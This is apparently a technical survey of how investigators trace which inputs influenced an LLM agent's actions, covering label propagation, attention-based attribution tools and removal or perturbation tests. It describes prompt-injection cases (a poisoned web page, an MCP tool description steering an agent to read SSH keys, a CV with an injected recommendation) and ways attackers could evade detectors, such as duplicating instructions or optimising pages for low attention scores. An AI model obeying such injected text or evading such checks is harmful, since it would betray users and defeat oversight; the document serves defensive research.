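Suppose command 12 installs version 2.3 of a library and turns off the signature check. The record lists all 12 pages read so far as equally weighted possible sources. It also doesn't distinguish between pages that were each enough to produce the command and pages that produced it only together. For example, if page 3 advised turning off signature checks and page 12 recommended the library, removing either page would have changed the command.

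The investigator also can't tell which part of the action a page affected. A tool request consists of a tool choice and arguments, and conservative propagation puts the same 12 labels on all of it. The repair depends on whether page 3 led the agent to install something, supplied the version number or turned off the signature check. A wrong version number can be corrected in one place, while a page that gets agents to skip signature checks may have affected other installations too.

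The last thing missing is how strongly a page affected the action. Xu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Crossing the NL/PL Divide*, developed a scale that helps here. They studied programs that insert values, such as a user's question, into placeholders in a prompt and then use the model's reply. They distinguish five levels by how much of the value survives in the reply:

- nothing visible;
- a signal, such as a score or a yes-or-no decision;
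- a compressed version, such as a summary;
- the same meaning in different words;
- the same words.

They also separate replies by form into natural language, structured data and executable code. One reply may reduce a product review to the digit 4, and another may turn a question into a database query that the program runs. Conservative propagation gives each reply the full label of its input.

The amount of information that survives does not determine how much damage it can do. An argument of 20 tokens, from a vocabulary of 128,000, can carry about 340 bits of information about a page. A choice among eight tools can carry at most three bits, but that is enough to pick the tool that deletes files.

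### How often a single call ignores an input

The false links in the 30-page session come from an assumption about what the agent used. In *Sightline*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured whether the inputs to single calls affected the replies. They collected calls to language models from 2,103 families of open-source repositories (a family is a repository and its copies). One model filled the placeholders in the prompts with plausible values based on the surrounding code, and four small open models answered the prompts. Three larger models then judged whether each value had reached the reply, meaning that the reply visibly reflected it or that it had determined a decision, a number or the format.

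Between 12% and 14% of the placeholders did not reach the reply, because the model ignored them, lacked the context to use them or refused the request. The conservative rule is therefore right about seven times in eight for a single call of this kind. The rate measures only visible use, so a value that changed the probabilities without leaving a visible trace counts as unused, even though the output depended on it.

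The share of inputs without a visible effect on the reply varies with the labelling. The first version of the study by Xu, Meng and colleagues used 24 labels. Two of the researchers derived 15 from theory, and nine more came from reading 200 sampled cases. A model then labelled 9,083 pairs of placeholder and reply, often giving a pair several labels. "Keyword Echo", for key terms that reappear in the reply, applied to 41.2% of pairs and "Ignored" to 13.2%. The four labels for inputs without a visible effect covered 15.4%. The current version has 25 labels and 8,119 pairs, and relies on agreement between models from different developers. In that version, only 7.0% of pairs had only such labels.

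The researchers then tested whether these labels could improve program slicing. A backward slice is the set of lines in a program that can affect a value at a chosen point. Without information about the model, a slicing tool has to include the code behind every placeholder. The researchers computed slices for 295 Python files with and without the variables that fed only unused placeholders. In the current version of the study, the labels shortened the slices by 1.1% on average, but 263 files had no such variables to leave out. The mean reduction was 10.1% in the other 32 files and 23.1% in the 14 of those 32 where the tool could remove lines. The largest cut reduced a slice from 26 lines to 9. The researchers checked all 70 removed lines by hand and found none that contributed to a reply.

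Removing labels did less well in a security test from the first version. The test covered 353 pairs of a placeholder and a dangerous operation, such as running generated code, and human reviewers decided that an attacker's text could get from one to the other in 110 of them. Assuming that the text could always get through found all 110 but raised 243 false alarms, a precision of 31.2%. Dropping the unused placeholders removed only 39 of those false alarms and lost two true flows. Most of the other false alarms occurred because the ordinary code after the call never passed the reply to the dangerous operation.

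### Why the rate does not carry over to long runs

A developer who writes a prompt template usually includes only what the task needs. The calls in the Sightline data have 1.7 placeholders on average. But an agent's context collects every file and page that any earlier step needed. If the 13% rate held for command 30, about four of its 30 pages would be unused, whereas 29 are unused in the example.

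Chains of calls add further errors. If 87% of the links at each call were true, independently of one another, all the links on a path through five calls would be true only about half the time. Even if every link is true, the path as a whole may be false. For example, a page may have influenced only the first sentence of a summary, and the summary may have influenced a command only through its second sentence. Changing the page would then have changed the summary but not the command.

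The share of false links in a long coding session is probably much higher than 13%, but neither study measured it. Xu, Meng and colleagues leave chained calls to future work. Sightline, a tool that predicts from attention weights which inputs a call used, handles one call at a time. Xu, Li and colleagues tested it on 120 steps of an agent under attack, but those steps averaged only 4.3 inputs each, and the researchers do not report how many of the inputs went unused.

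### What the record can still rule out

An investigator can still use conservative labels to rule sources out. If the labels are complete and a command does not carry a page's label, changing that page alone could not have changed the command. The 30-page session has 30 × 30 = 900 page-command pairs. The record rules out 435 of them because the agent read the page after running the command.

An investigator can rule out much more across sessions. Suppose an attacker altered page 5, and a company's agents ran 500 sessions that week. If 12 sessions loaded the page, and nothing they stored or sent reached the other 488, the investigator can clear those 488 without reading any model replies. This works however long the sessions were and however many false links they contain.

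Exclusion, however, is very sensitive to gaps in the log. Suppose the agent read pages 5 and 7 before command 9, but the log lacks the read of page 5. An investigator would correctly conclude that page 7 could have influenced the command, but would wrongly rule out page 5. Rao found that nearly all the investigation tools surveyed assume complete data, and reports from experience that some machines are poorly monitored, important logs may be missing and access to others may be restricted. For an agent, a complete record must include its stored memories and its sub-agents' messages as well as its contexts.

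Even if an investigator rules out a source, its content may have reached the model another way. The attacker may have published the same instruction on another page, or the developer may have read it and typed it into the request. If the page is old enough, the model may have learned the text in training.

A source can also affect an action without entering any context. For example, an ordinary program might read a status file and start the agent only if the file contains the word "urgent". The file's contents determine whether the agent runs, but the agent's commands don't carry the file's label if the logger labels only what goes into the context. The operating system's graph still connects the file to the program and the program to the agent, so an investigator has to check both the labels and the graph before ruling the file out.

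## Attention weights as evidence of what the model used

In the session with 30 web pages, the last command carries 30 labels, and an investigator can't tell from the log which pages are more likely to have influenced it. The model's attention weights might help. While a model produces a reply, it calculates an attention weight for every earlier token it can attend to, and anyone who runs the model can save these weights. If the model gave most of the weight to page 30 and almost none to page 5 while generating the last command, page 30 seems more likely to have influenced the command.

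### Adding up the weights

Each layer of a transformer calculates attention several times in parallel. These parallel calculations are called heads, and each has its own way of computing queries, keys and values. Qwen3-8B, an open model with 36 layers of 32 heads, has 1,152 of them. In any one head, the attention that position t pays to a passage S is the sum of the weights on the passage's tokens:

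m(t, S) = Σ_{i ∈ S} α(t, i).

A reply has many tokens, so most tools average m over all the positions that produce the reply. Suppose a passage of three tokens gets the weights 0.10, 0.05 and 0.01 when the model produces the first token, and 0.30, 0.02 and 0 when it produces the second. The sums are 0.16 and 0.32, and their average, 0.24, is the passage's score in this head.

The simplest next step is to average over all heads, but this is unreliable because heads do different things. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) shows a model answering a question about the shortest field goal in a football report. One head put high weights on the three field goal distances in the report, while two others put high weights on seemingly unrelated text. The paper's method, AT2, gives each head its own coefficient. To fit the coefficients, the researchers removed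 random parts of many training contexts and measured how the probability of the reply changed. Once fitted, AT2 can score a new reply from its attention weights without removing anything.

Summing attention weights over a passage favours long pages, while averaging them over all its tokens can hide one decisive sentence in a page of boilerplate. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025), a method for finding malicious text after an attack, averages only the few highest token weights. The weights in a head add up to 1, so if two pages contain the same instruction, each may get only part of the attention. AttnTrace therefore scores the texts in many random subsets of the context and averages the results. On one question-answering dataset, it found malicious instructions with 95% precision and recall in about 10 seconds per case, compared with 80% and more than 100 seconds for a method based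 on removing texts.

### Importance and flow

Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether attention weights explain a model's output. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that attention weights often did not correlate with gradients, which measure how fast the output changes when an input changes slightly, and that very different sets of weights could lead to equivalent predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that these alternative weights were set independently of the parameters that compute them. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) summarises their view as attention being "an explanation, not the explanation", and notes that both sides relied mainly on experiments.

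According to *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021), Serrano and Smith removed words from a text to see how quickly a classifier's decision flipped. Rankings that combined attention with its gradient predicted this better than rankings based on attention alone.

The dispute was about whether the words with the largest weights mattered most. To remove a label, an investigator instead needs an upper limit on how much a passage with a small weight could have affected the output. Attention might provide such a limit even if it ranks the important passages badly, because the limit doesn't have to show how much effect a passage actually had.

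### Guessing which messages to hide

Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RTBAS*, use attention to decide which labels a tool call should inherit. Like Serrano and Smith, they combine each weight with its gradient. For input token i and output token o, the score is

A(i, o) = Σ | α(o, i) · ∂L(o)/∂α(o, i) |,

where the sum runs over all heads and layers, and L(o) is the loss, which is higher the less probable the model finds the output token. The score estimates how much the loss would change if the input token were hidden.

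Zhong and colleagues ran their agents on GPT-4o and Claude, whose attention weights weren't available, so they ran the agents' logs through OPT-125m, an open model with only 125 million parameters, and used its attention as a proxy. The logs came from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do tasks such as banking and booking travel while some tool results contain injected instructions. The researchers collected 3,424 pairs of an input and a tool call, and labelled each pair as dependent or not by matching text patterns and by using known relations between tools, such as a flight booking that depends on a flight search.

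Zhong and colleagues scaled the scores so that the highest in each context was 1. Between 74% and 86% of unrelated pairs scored below 0.2, compared with 14% of dependent pairs with GPT-4o and 44% with Claude. They conclude that a small model's attention captures dependence in much larger models. The scores clearly contain some information, but a tool that dropped every label scoring below 0.2 would lose nearly half of the true links in Claude's logs.

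The full system uses a trained screener instead of a fixed threshold. For each message, it takes the total, the average and several percentiles of the scores and passes them to a small neural network that goes through the messages in order. Zhong and colleagues trained this network on 40 AgentDojo cases, and it was right 81% of the time on test data. RTBAS can tolerate this error rate because of what it does next:

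1. The agent's model drafts a tool call from the context.
2. The screener picks the messages that the draft seems to depend on, and RTBAS joins their labels.
3. RTBAS blanks out every message whose own label the joined label does not cover.
4. The model runs again on what is left. If the policy for the requested tool does not allow the joined label, RTBAS asks the user.

Suppose the screener misses an injected message. If the joined label does not cover that message, RTBAS blanks it out, so the model that makes the final call never receives it. If the screener picked another message that is just as untrusted, the joined label covers both, and the model still receives the injected text. But the call then carries the untrusted label, so RTBAS asks the user before running any tool whose policy forbids that label. The mistake may still spoil the task, but it doesn't let a forbidden call run without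 asking the user. RTBAS therefore uses attention only to guess which messages the model can do without, and relies on blanking out messages and checking the label for safety.

In 629 AgentDojo attack cases, RTBAS stopped every attack that violated its policy. GPT-4o was the agent, and the small open model Phi-3-Mini supplied the attention weights. The share of tasks the agent completed fell by about 3% under attack and 7.4% without one. In a separate test of 37 cases involving private data, RTBAS asked for unnecessary confirmation 16% of the time, compared with 30% for a system that always asks.

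The labels worked much less well as provenance. Zhong and colleagues checked how often a tool call's label listed exactly the right categories of private data. The attention screener's labels were right 57.3% of the time, compared with 56.7% for attaching every label and 70.0% for a second language model that read the messages and named the relevant ones.

### Tool descriptions that steer a call

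Some attacks leave almost no trace in a log of actions. Many agents find their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard under which each tool's provider supplies a description that goes directly into the model's context. A malicious provider can use this description to instruct the agent, for example, to read the user's SSH key file before creating a directory. The agent then reads the file with a legitimate tool. The malicious tool never runs, so the log contains no action by it.

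*MINDGUARD* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) looks for such descriptions in the attention weights. For each tool call, it builds a small graph with edges to the call from the user's request, the tool descriptions and earlier results. It keeps separate edges for the choice of tool and for the arguments, so it can distinguish a description that made the agent send an email from one that changed the recipient.

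MindGuard has to clean the weights first, because some tokens, called attention sinks, attract a lot of attention whatever the text is about. Of the 80 tokens that receive the most attention, MindGuard discards those whose attention comes almost evenly from all parts of the output. It then squares the remaining weights before adding them up, so that many tiny weights count for less than one large one. For example, 100 weights of 0.001 have the same sum as a single weight of 0.1, but after squaring, the single weight contributes 100 times as much.

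Finally, MindGuard compares each tool that the agent did not call with the two sources that ought to explain the call:

ratio = score of the uncalled tool / (score of the user's request + score of the called tool).

With scores of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.4, the ratio is 1.2, which exceeds a threshold of 0.9 and raises an alarm.

At that threshold, MindGuard caught 91.2% of 68 successful attacks on Qwen3-8B. It gave false alarms on 0.9% of normal calls when the context contained a malicious description, and on none when all descriptions were harmless. It identified the right tool in 95.5% to 100% of the attacks it detected, depending on the model.

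These are good results for a narrow problem. The description of a tool that the agent doesn't call should rarely matter, so any strong link to it is suspicious. This does not hold for web pages, which an agent reads because they should affect what it does. Wang and colleagues also say that their argument is heuristic and that attention is not strictly causal.

Chen (2026), in *Looking Is Not Picking*, studied cases in which a model attends most to one tool's description but chooses another tool. Three open models, with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, each chose tools for 300 tasks from a public benchmark and chose the wrong tool in 198 of the 900 cases. In 80% of these failures, the correct tool's description received the most attention, compared with 21% expected by chance. In those cases, an investigator who took the most-attended description as the source of the chosen tool would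 have been wrong.

Chen then changed the attention directly. Adding 8 to the attention scores of the correct description's tokens fixed 90.9% of the failures and broke 2.7% of the earlier successes, while moving the correct tool to the top of the list fixed only 18.2% of the failures. Attention can therefore change which tool the model chooses. But adding 8 to a score multiplies its exponential by almost 3,000, so the experiment shows the effect of much stronger attention than was recorded. In the failed cases, the recorded attention was evidently not enough for the model to choose the correct tool.

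### What a small weight proves

Sightline, the tool by Xu and colleagues that predicts which inputs a call used, starts from a theorem about flow. Take one head, and let o be the weighted sum of values that it produces at position t. A change to token s can affect o in two ways. It can change the token's value v_s, or it can change the token's key and with it the score z_s, which shifts the weights of all the tokens. For small changes,

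change in o ≈ α(t, s) · [change in v_s + (v_s − o) · change in z_s].

Both terms contain the same weight α(t, s), so even the effect through the key shrinks with the token's own weight.

In the earlier example, three tokens with scores of 2, 0 and −3 have weights of 0.876, 0.118 and 0.006. If their values are 1, 0 and 5, o is 0.905. If the third score then rises by 0.1, the formula predicts that o will rise by about 0.0024.

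In an ordinary transformer, only attention moves data between positions, so the rest of a layer can amplify a change but not carry it to another position. Xu and colleagues follow a change through the layers and multiply it at each move by the attention weight and by a limit on the local amplification. Adding up the products for all routes from a passage to the output gives an upper bound on the passage's effect. If no route leads from the passage to the output, the effect is zero. They checked the proofs of this and their other results with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

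The theorem holds to first order, meaning for changes small enough that the output changes in proportion. Replacing one web page with another is too large a change for this. Suppose a different passage raises the third score in the example from −3 to 5. The formula predicts an output of about 1.10, but the actual output is 4.78 because the third token now has 95% of the weight.

The theorem also rules out very little in practice, because with full attention every passage has a route to every later output. Nor does it account for the state-space layers in hybrid models, where a passage can make a layer discard its running summary without receiving any attention.

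Xu and colleagues then prove that a passage's attention weight, whether large or small, doesn't establish whether the output used the passage. A head can put almost all its weight on a passage that has no effect on the output, because the head's output matrix cancels the values or because another head adds the same amount with the opposite sign. A passage can also determine the output when its weight is tiny, which is more worrying for an investigator. Suppose a head chooses between a passage and a sink token whose score is 0, and the passage's score is 20u, where u depends on what the passage says. If u is −1, the passage's weight is about 2 × 10⁻⁹. If u is 1, its weight is almost 1 and the model picks a different token. The passage's content therefore determines which token the model picks, even when the recorded weight is close to zero. Xu and colleagues compare this to a branch that a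 program did not take, where the code in the branch never ran but the condition still determined what the program did.

Their data contained no case this extreme, which is reassuring about ordinary prompts. In Qwen3-8B, each of the 11,746 inputs that had visibly affected the reply scored at least 0.01 in 11 or more attention heads, and the typical one did so in over 1,000.

### Learning which attention counts

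Xu and colleagues show that any rule that treats more attention as more evidence of use must sometimes fail. For example, one head might put a weight of 0.6 on passage A and 0.4 on passage B, while a second head attends only to A and subtracts 0.6 times what the first head would copy from A at full weight. A's contribution cancels out and B's remains, although A received more attention in both heads. A tool can get this case right only if it treats attention in some heads as evidence against a passage's use.

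Sightline learns from labelled examples which heads to trust. It runs the model once on the recorded prompt and reply, and for each passage and head it records three numbers:

- the average attention from the positions that produce the reply;
- the highest attention from any one of those positions, because a short decision may depend on a single strong link;
- the passage's share of the attention that the head pays to the prompt, leaving out the first token, which is often a sink.

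It takes logarithms, so that the difference between 0.001 and 0.01 counts as much as the difference between 0.01 and 0.1. For Qwen3-8B, this gives 3 × 1,152 = 3,456 numbers per passage. Logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no predictions, combines them into one score using positive and negative coefficients. In one example call, a user's query scored +5.7 and a delimiter that the reply didn't use scored −6.7.

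A tool could simply remove the label of every passage with a negative score, but nobody would know how often it removed a true one. Sightline sets its threshold by conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns any score into a decision with a known error rate. Xu and colleagues take n groups of calls with known answers. Each group is a family of repositories, because calls from the same project tend to go wrong together. From each family they draw one input that really affected a reply and note its score. For a permitted miss rate of a, the threshold is the k-th smallest of these scores, with

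k = ⌊a(n + 1)⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. Sightline then removes the label of any input that scores below the threshold.

With 199 families and a miss rate of 1%, k is ⌊0.01 × 200⌋ = 2. If the three lowest scores are −1.9, −1.2 and −0.8, the threshold is the second lowest, −1.2. If a new true link comes from a 200th family that is exchangeable with the others, meaning that the order of the families carries no information, its score is equally likely to take any of the 200 ranks. The score falls below the threshold only if it is one of the two lowest, and the probability of that is at most 2/200, or 1%. With only 98 families, k would be zero, and Sightline would keep every label.

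This guarantee doesn't depend on attention and would hold even for random scores, although they would remove few false links. Attention determines how many false links the tool can remove at a given miss rate.

### Results on programs, closed models and agents

Xu and colleagues trained Sightline on 8,105 pairs of an input and a reply, or on part of them, and tested it on prompts from 2,103 other repository families. The test used four open models: Qwen3-8B, Granite 4.2 3B, Gemma 4 E2B and the hybrid Nemotron 3 Nano 4B. With each method set to miss about 1% of true links, the attention-based methods removed these percentages of the false ones:

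| Method | Qwen | Granite | Gemma | Nemotron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sightline | 65.6 | 58.5 | 61.6 | 43.9 |
| RTBAS screener | 29.4 | 19.3 | 14.7 | 26.8 |
| AttnTrace | 26.8 | 22.4 | 21.8 | 25.4 |
| AT2 | 15.2 | 18.1 | 37.7 | 1.1 |

When Xu and colleagues set the threshold on a different collection of programs, Sightline still removed 43.8% to 60.1%. Sightline had an advantage because it was trained on the same kind of labels used in the test. But when the researchers gave those labels to all seven competing methods, including those that remove inputs, they still scored lower than Sightline on every model. Averaging the attention heads within each layer, instead of keeping them separate, lowered accuracy by 6.6 to 13.7 points on a 100-point scale.

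For a record of single calls, the gain is modest. Suppose 1,000 links include 130 false ones, close to the rate among these prompts. Removing 60% of the false links and 1% of the true ones leaves about 861 true and 52 false. The share of true links rises from 87% to 94%.

Many agents use closed models, whose attention only the provider can record. For these, Sightline runs an open model, called a surrogate, on the recorded prompt and reply and uses its attention instead. Xu and colleagues tested this by treating each of their four models as closed and using the other three as surrogates. Using a surrogate changed accuracy by −0.4 points on average, with a range of −4.2 to +3.2. For Nemotron's replies, attention from each of the three ordinary transformers gave more accurate results than attention from Nemotron's own few attention layers.

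This makes the method much more useful, but the surrogate's weights show how a different model connects the prompt with the reply, and the theorem limits the flow inside that different model. If the original model connects the texts differently, the surrogate's weights won't show it. The tests also used only small open models, so they don't show how well a surrogate would work for the largest closed ones. A surrogate also needs text it can read, and in a compacted Codex session, part of the context is an encrypted item that only the provider can open.

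The agent test used recorded AgentDojo sessions in which Qwen3-8B was under attack. Xu and colleagues examined 517 pairs of an input and a tool call, drawn from 120 steps in 106 sessions. They set the permitted miss rate at 5% instead of 1%. About 85 of the sessions were available for setting each threshold, and with a miss rate of 1% the formula would have given k = 0.

Sightline removed 50.0% of the label creep, the labels that conservative propagation had attached from inputs the call did not use. AttnTrace removed 38.3%, and no other method removed more than 15.7%. The researchers then applied a policy that blocks any call with side effects if it carries an untrusted label, and it blocked all 34 attack calls.

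Conservative propagation would also have blocked all 34 attacks, so the gain is removing half of the unnecessary labels without letting an attack through. However, zero failures in only 34 attacks is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 8%. Sightline was also less accurate here than on ordinary programs. Given one input that affected the call and one that did not, it ranked them correctly about 85% of the time, compared with at least 93% in the main test. A long coding session, with many more inputs per step, may well be harder.

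### How far the 1% guarantee reaches

The guarantee is an average over many calls and many possible calibration samples. It doesn't mean that any particular removed label has a 1% chance of being a true link. In a check on Qwen3-8B with the overall miss rate set at 5%, Sightline missed 10.1% of true links among the replies where the model was most confident. Misses also accumulate across calls. If each call has an independent 1% chance of a miss, a trace through 30 calls in a row stays intact only about 74% of the time.

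The 1% also depends on what counts as a true link, which GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1 decided by majority vote. Each model first answered separately, then saw the others' reasons and could change its answer. The models' agreement was substantial but not perfect, and two of the researchers agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another.

The researchers also checked the labels by planting unique names, numbers and web addresses in prompts. Sightline found all 476 cases in which the reply repeated the planted value. But copying is the easiest kind of use to detect, and neither the planted values nor the judges cover influence that leaves no visible trace.

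A language model had also invented the inputs, based on the surrounding code. Three researchers judged 95 of 100 such values plausible. When other models invented new values for a sample of 100, the finding on whether the input had affected the reply stayed the same in 96% to 98% of cases. This is good evidence that the results don't depend on one model's inventions. But all these values are guesses about ordinary use, and Sightline removed invented values more often than constants it found in the code.

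Deliberate attacks are a more serious problem because they break the assumption of exchangeability. An attacker can try many versions of a web page and publish the one with the lowest score, so the page isn't a random draw from the same source as the calibration data. The proof about tiny weights shows that in some models a passage can determine the output while receiving almost no attention, but it doesn't show how to write such a passage for a real model. The AgentDojo attacks were not adapted to Sightline, so the 34 blocked calls don't show how well it handles attacks that are.

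There is a little evidence from the other tools. Wang, Geng and colleagues report that AttnTrace withstood an attack optimised against it, which is encouraging but covers only one method of attack. MindGuard argues that attackers would struggle to adapt because they can't see the attention inside a closed model. This argument doesn't apply when the investigator uses an open model as a surrogate, because an attacker who knows or guesses which model it is can run it too.

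In the datefix case, suppose Sightline gives the web page a very low score and the project file a high one. The investigator has good reason to open the project file first. But if an attacker wrote the page, they may have designed it to get a low score, so the investigator still has to check the page before clearing the website.

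## Testing dependence by removing or perturbing inputs

Attention weights describe the run that took place. An investigator who has the model can also change its context and run it again, for example to test whether the agent would have installed datefix but for the web page. Lawyers call this a but-for question.

If changing a passage changes the output or its probability, the output depends on that passage. A change that has no effect doesn't rule out dependence, because a different change to the passage might have had one.

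### Removing one passage at a time

The simplest test deletes one passage and measures how much less likely the recorded reply becomes. If C is the context, s_i a passage in it and R the recorded reply, the leave-one-out score is

LOO(i) = log P(R | C) − log P(R | C without s_i).

The investigator can give the model the shortened context followed by the recorded reply, and add up the log-probabilities of the recorded tokens, without generating a new reply. For 30 web pages, this takes 31 passes through the model, one with the full context and one with each page removed. It also requires access to the probabilities, which providers of closed models often withhold.

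In the earlier example, deleting the web page lowered the probability of the datefix token from 0.982 to 0.976, which gives a score of 0.006. When the two candidate packages were almost tied, deleting the page lowered the probability from 0.550 to 0.475, which gives a score of 0.146.

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes passages that led the model to a statement from passages that support it. If a model misreads a page and installs the wrong version of a package, no text in the context supports the command. An investigator who searches the log for the version number will find nothing, but deleting the misread page would change the command.

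The investigator also has to choose which part of the reply to score. Models often write a sentence before a tool call, such as "The test needs datefix, so I will install it." Suppose deleting the web page lowers the probability of this sentence from 0.5 to 0.05, but the command follows the sentence with probability 0.99 either way. The command alone then scores zero, while the sentence and the command together score log 10, or about 2.3. Scoring everything the model wrote in that call is therefore safer. But a longer reply can be worded in more ways, so deleting a page may make the recorded wording less likely without making the installation less likely.

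### Removing passages at random

ContextCite, the method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues developed, removes many passages at a time:

1. For each of n runs, it keeps or drops every passage at random, with equal chances. Let v_i be 1 if passage i stays and 0 if it goes.
2. It computes the probability f(v) of the recorded reply in each shortened context.
3. It fits a linear formula to the results:

log( f(v) / (1 − f(v)) ) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d.

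The weight w_i is the score of passage i. The left side is the logit of the probability. A logit suits a linear formula better than a probability does, because it can take any value, while a probability has to stay between 0 and 1. In both datefix examples, deleting the page lowers the logit by 0.3, although the leave-one-out scores differ by a factor of 23.

ContextCite fits the weights with LASSO, a form of linear regression that sets many weights to exactly zero. It can use fewer runs than there are passages because a reply often relies on only a few passages, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues explain in their later work on attention. In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences. With 32 runs, ContextCite identified two sentences as mainly responsible for the answer, and the effect of removing both was roughly the sum of the effects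 of removing each one alone.

*AttriBoT* (2024) offers other ways to approximate leave-one-out scores with less computation. One computes the scores on a smaller model, but the smaller the model, the less its scores agreed with the original model's.

In 2026, Xu and colleagues, who developed Sightline, tested both removal methods on their collection of single calls from open-source programs. They used a 100-point accuracy measure, where treating every input as used scores about 47. Across the four models, leave-one-out scored 75.2 to 78.8, ContextCite 76.6 to 79.1, and Sightline 81.1 to 86.7. When each method was set to miss about 1% of the true links, leave-one-out removed 13% to 19% of the false ones and ContextCite removed 15% to 19%.

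Random removal brought almost no gain in this test, but the calls had only 1.7 inputs on average. A call with two inputs has only four combinations, so 32 random runs mostly repeat the same ones. ContextCite can help more when an agent's context contains dozens of pages, but the test did not include such cases.

### Two copies of the same instruction

Suppose the project file and the web page both tell the agent to install datefix, and either instruction is enough. The middle column of the table shows the probability that the agent installs it. The last column shows the probability in a different case, where the project file tells the agent to use whatever date package the web page recommends, and the page names datefix.

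| Texts in the context | Either text is enough | Both texts are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Project file and web page | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Project file only | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Web page only | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Neither | 0.02 | 0.02 |

When either text alone is enough to cause the installation, both get a leave-one-out score of zero. An investigator who applied the but-for test to each text separately would clear them both, although removing both together prevents the installation. Philosophers call this overdetermination. Xu and colleagues prove more generally that removing interchangeable copies changes the output only if every copy is removed. An attacker could exploit this by publishing the same instruction on two websites that the agent is likely to read.

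Random removals can detect the copies, because about a quarter of the runs drop both. A linear fit to the four rows, without the LASSO penalty that pushes weights toward zero, gives each text a weight of 3.9. Detection gets harder with more copies. With five, only one run in 32 on average drops them all, so there is a 36% chance that none of 32 runs will, and the fit then finds no effect.

Xu and colleagues measured the problem by adding one or two extra copies of an input to a prompt, together with an unrelated text. They kept only cases in which the reply still contained the input's value, so the input had clearly been used. They scored each method by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen true input above a randomly chosen unused one, so guessing gets 50%. With two extra copies, leave-one-out fell from 92.9–96.6% to 54.0–68.8%. ContextCite scored 64.9–90.4%, and Sightline scored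 at least 99.0%.

When both texts are needed, removing either one prevents the installation, so each gets a leave-one-out score of log(0.98/0.02), or 3.9. The scores add up to 7.8, twice the effect of removing both texts together. The linear fit again gives each text a weight of 3.9, as it did when either text was enough, so ContextCite's weights don't show which repair is needed. If both texts were needed, correcting one stops the installation, but if either was enough, someone has to correct both.

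Testing every combination of passages would settle the matter, but d passages have 2^d combinations. Thirty pages have more than a billion, which would take almost seven years to test at 0.2 seconds per pass, roughly what Xu and colleagues measured for short prompts on small models. Removing each page and each pair of pages takes only 465 passes, and would reveal an instruction repeated on two pages but not on three. A faster check is to search the context for "datefix" and remove all the pages that mention it at once, though this misses a page that describes the package without naming it.

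### Perturbing a passage slightly

Geometric Information Flow (GIF), the method of Štorek and colleagues, leaves the passage in place and measures how sensitive the next token is to tiny changes in it. We can imagine adding small random numbers U, drawn from a Gaussian with variance τ, to the passage's embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent its tokens before the first layer) while leaving the rest of the context unchanged. If the next token Y depends on the passage, its probabilities will shift.

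GIF expresses this shift as mutual information, the average amount that someone who observes Y learns about U:

I(U; Y) = H(average distribution of Y) − average of H(distribution of Y given U).

H is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. If the perturbations never change the probabilities, the two terms are equal and the mutual information is zero. Computing it exactly would mean averaging over all possible perturbations, so Štorek and colleagues approximate the model by a linear one near the recorded context. Their formula is

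GIF(τ) = ½ log det(I + τM), where M = Jᵀ Wᵀ F W J.

I is the identity matrix. J describes how the final hidden state changes when the passage's embeddings change, and W turns hidden states into logits. F, the Fisher matrix, describes how much a change in the logits shifts the probabilities. It equals diag(p) − ppᵀ, where p is the list of next-token probabilities.

The determinant combines the strengths of all the independent directions in which the embeddings can move. These strengths are the eigenvalues of M, written λ₁, λ₂ and so on, and GIF(τ) = ½ Σ log(1 + τλ_k). For example, if one direction has τλ = 3 and the others have τλ = 0, GIF(τ) is ½ log₂ 4, or 1 bit.

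For a passage of 100 tokens, M can have hundreds of thousands of rows, so the software estimates the sum of the eigenvalues from random probes without building the matrix. On 150 test tokens, the resulting ranking of the context had a correlation of 0.957 with the exact ranking at the coarsest setting and 0.988 at the finest.

Štorek and colleagues prove that GIF is "locally sound", which means that

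I(U; Y) ≤ GIF(τ) + o(τ) as τ → 0.

The term o(τ) is an error that shrinks faster than τ. The proof, which was checked with Lean, assumes that the model behaves smoothly near the recorded context. It covers only how very small perturbations of one passage affect one next token, not a whole reply or a chain of model calls. Replacing one web page with another, or even changing a single word, also falls outside it, because tokens have fixed embeddings and the step from one to another is usually not tiny.

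The paper's main example is an agent that screens job applicants and is told to recommend only candidates with at least five years of professional experience in Python and machine learning. One applicant has two years of JavaScript and some Python, but the CV contains an instruction to recommend the candidate anyway, at a salary of $200,000, and the agent does so. GIF estimates that 82 bits flow into the recommendation from the injected instruction, 27 from the hiring criteria and 16 from the rest of the context.

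The ranking is clearly right, but the numbers are harder to interpret. One token from a vocabulary of 128,000 can carry at most 17 bits. Either the 82 bits cover many tokens, although the theorem covers only one at a time, or they greatly overstate the true amount. The comparison between the passages is more useful than the totals.

### Scores when the model is confident

Xu and colleagues prove that GIF scores approach zero as the model becomes certain of the next token, unless its logits become correspondingly more sensitive. The cause is the matrix F. When one probability is close to 1, even large changes in the logits barely move the probabilities.

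Suppose that the model chooses between datefix and another package, and that the logit gap in favour of datefix is βu. The number u depends on what the web page says, and β is the strength of its effect. For the recorded page u is 1, so the probability of datefix is p = 1/(1 + exp(−β)), and the sum of the eigenvalues for u is

β² p (1 − p).

This is 0.28 if β is 4 and 0.0000008 if β is 20, so making the page's effect five times stronger reduces its score almost to zero. Yet in both cases, a page with u = −1 would make the model pick the other package. Scores based on the gradient of the log-probability fail in the same way.

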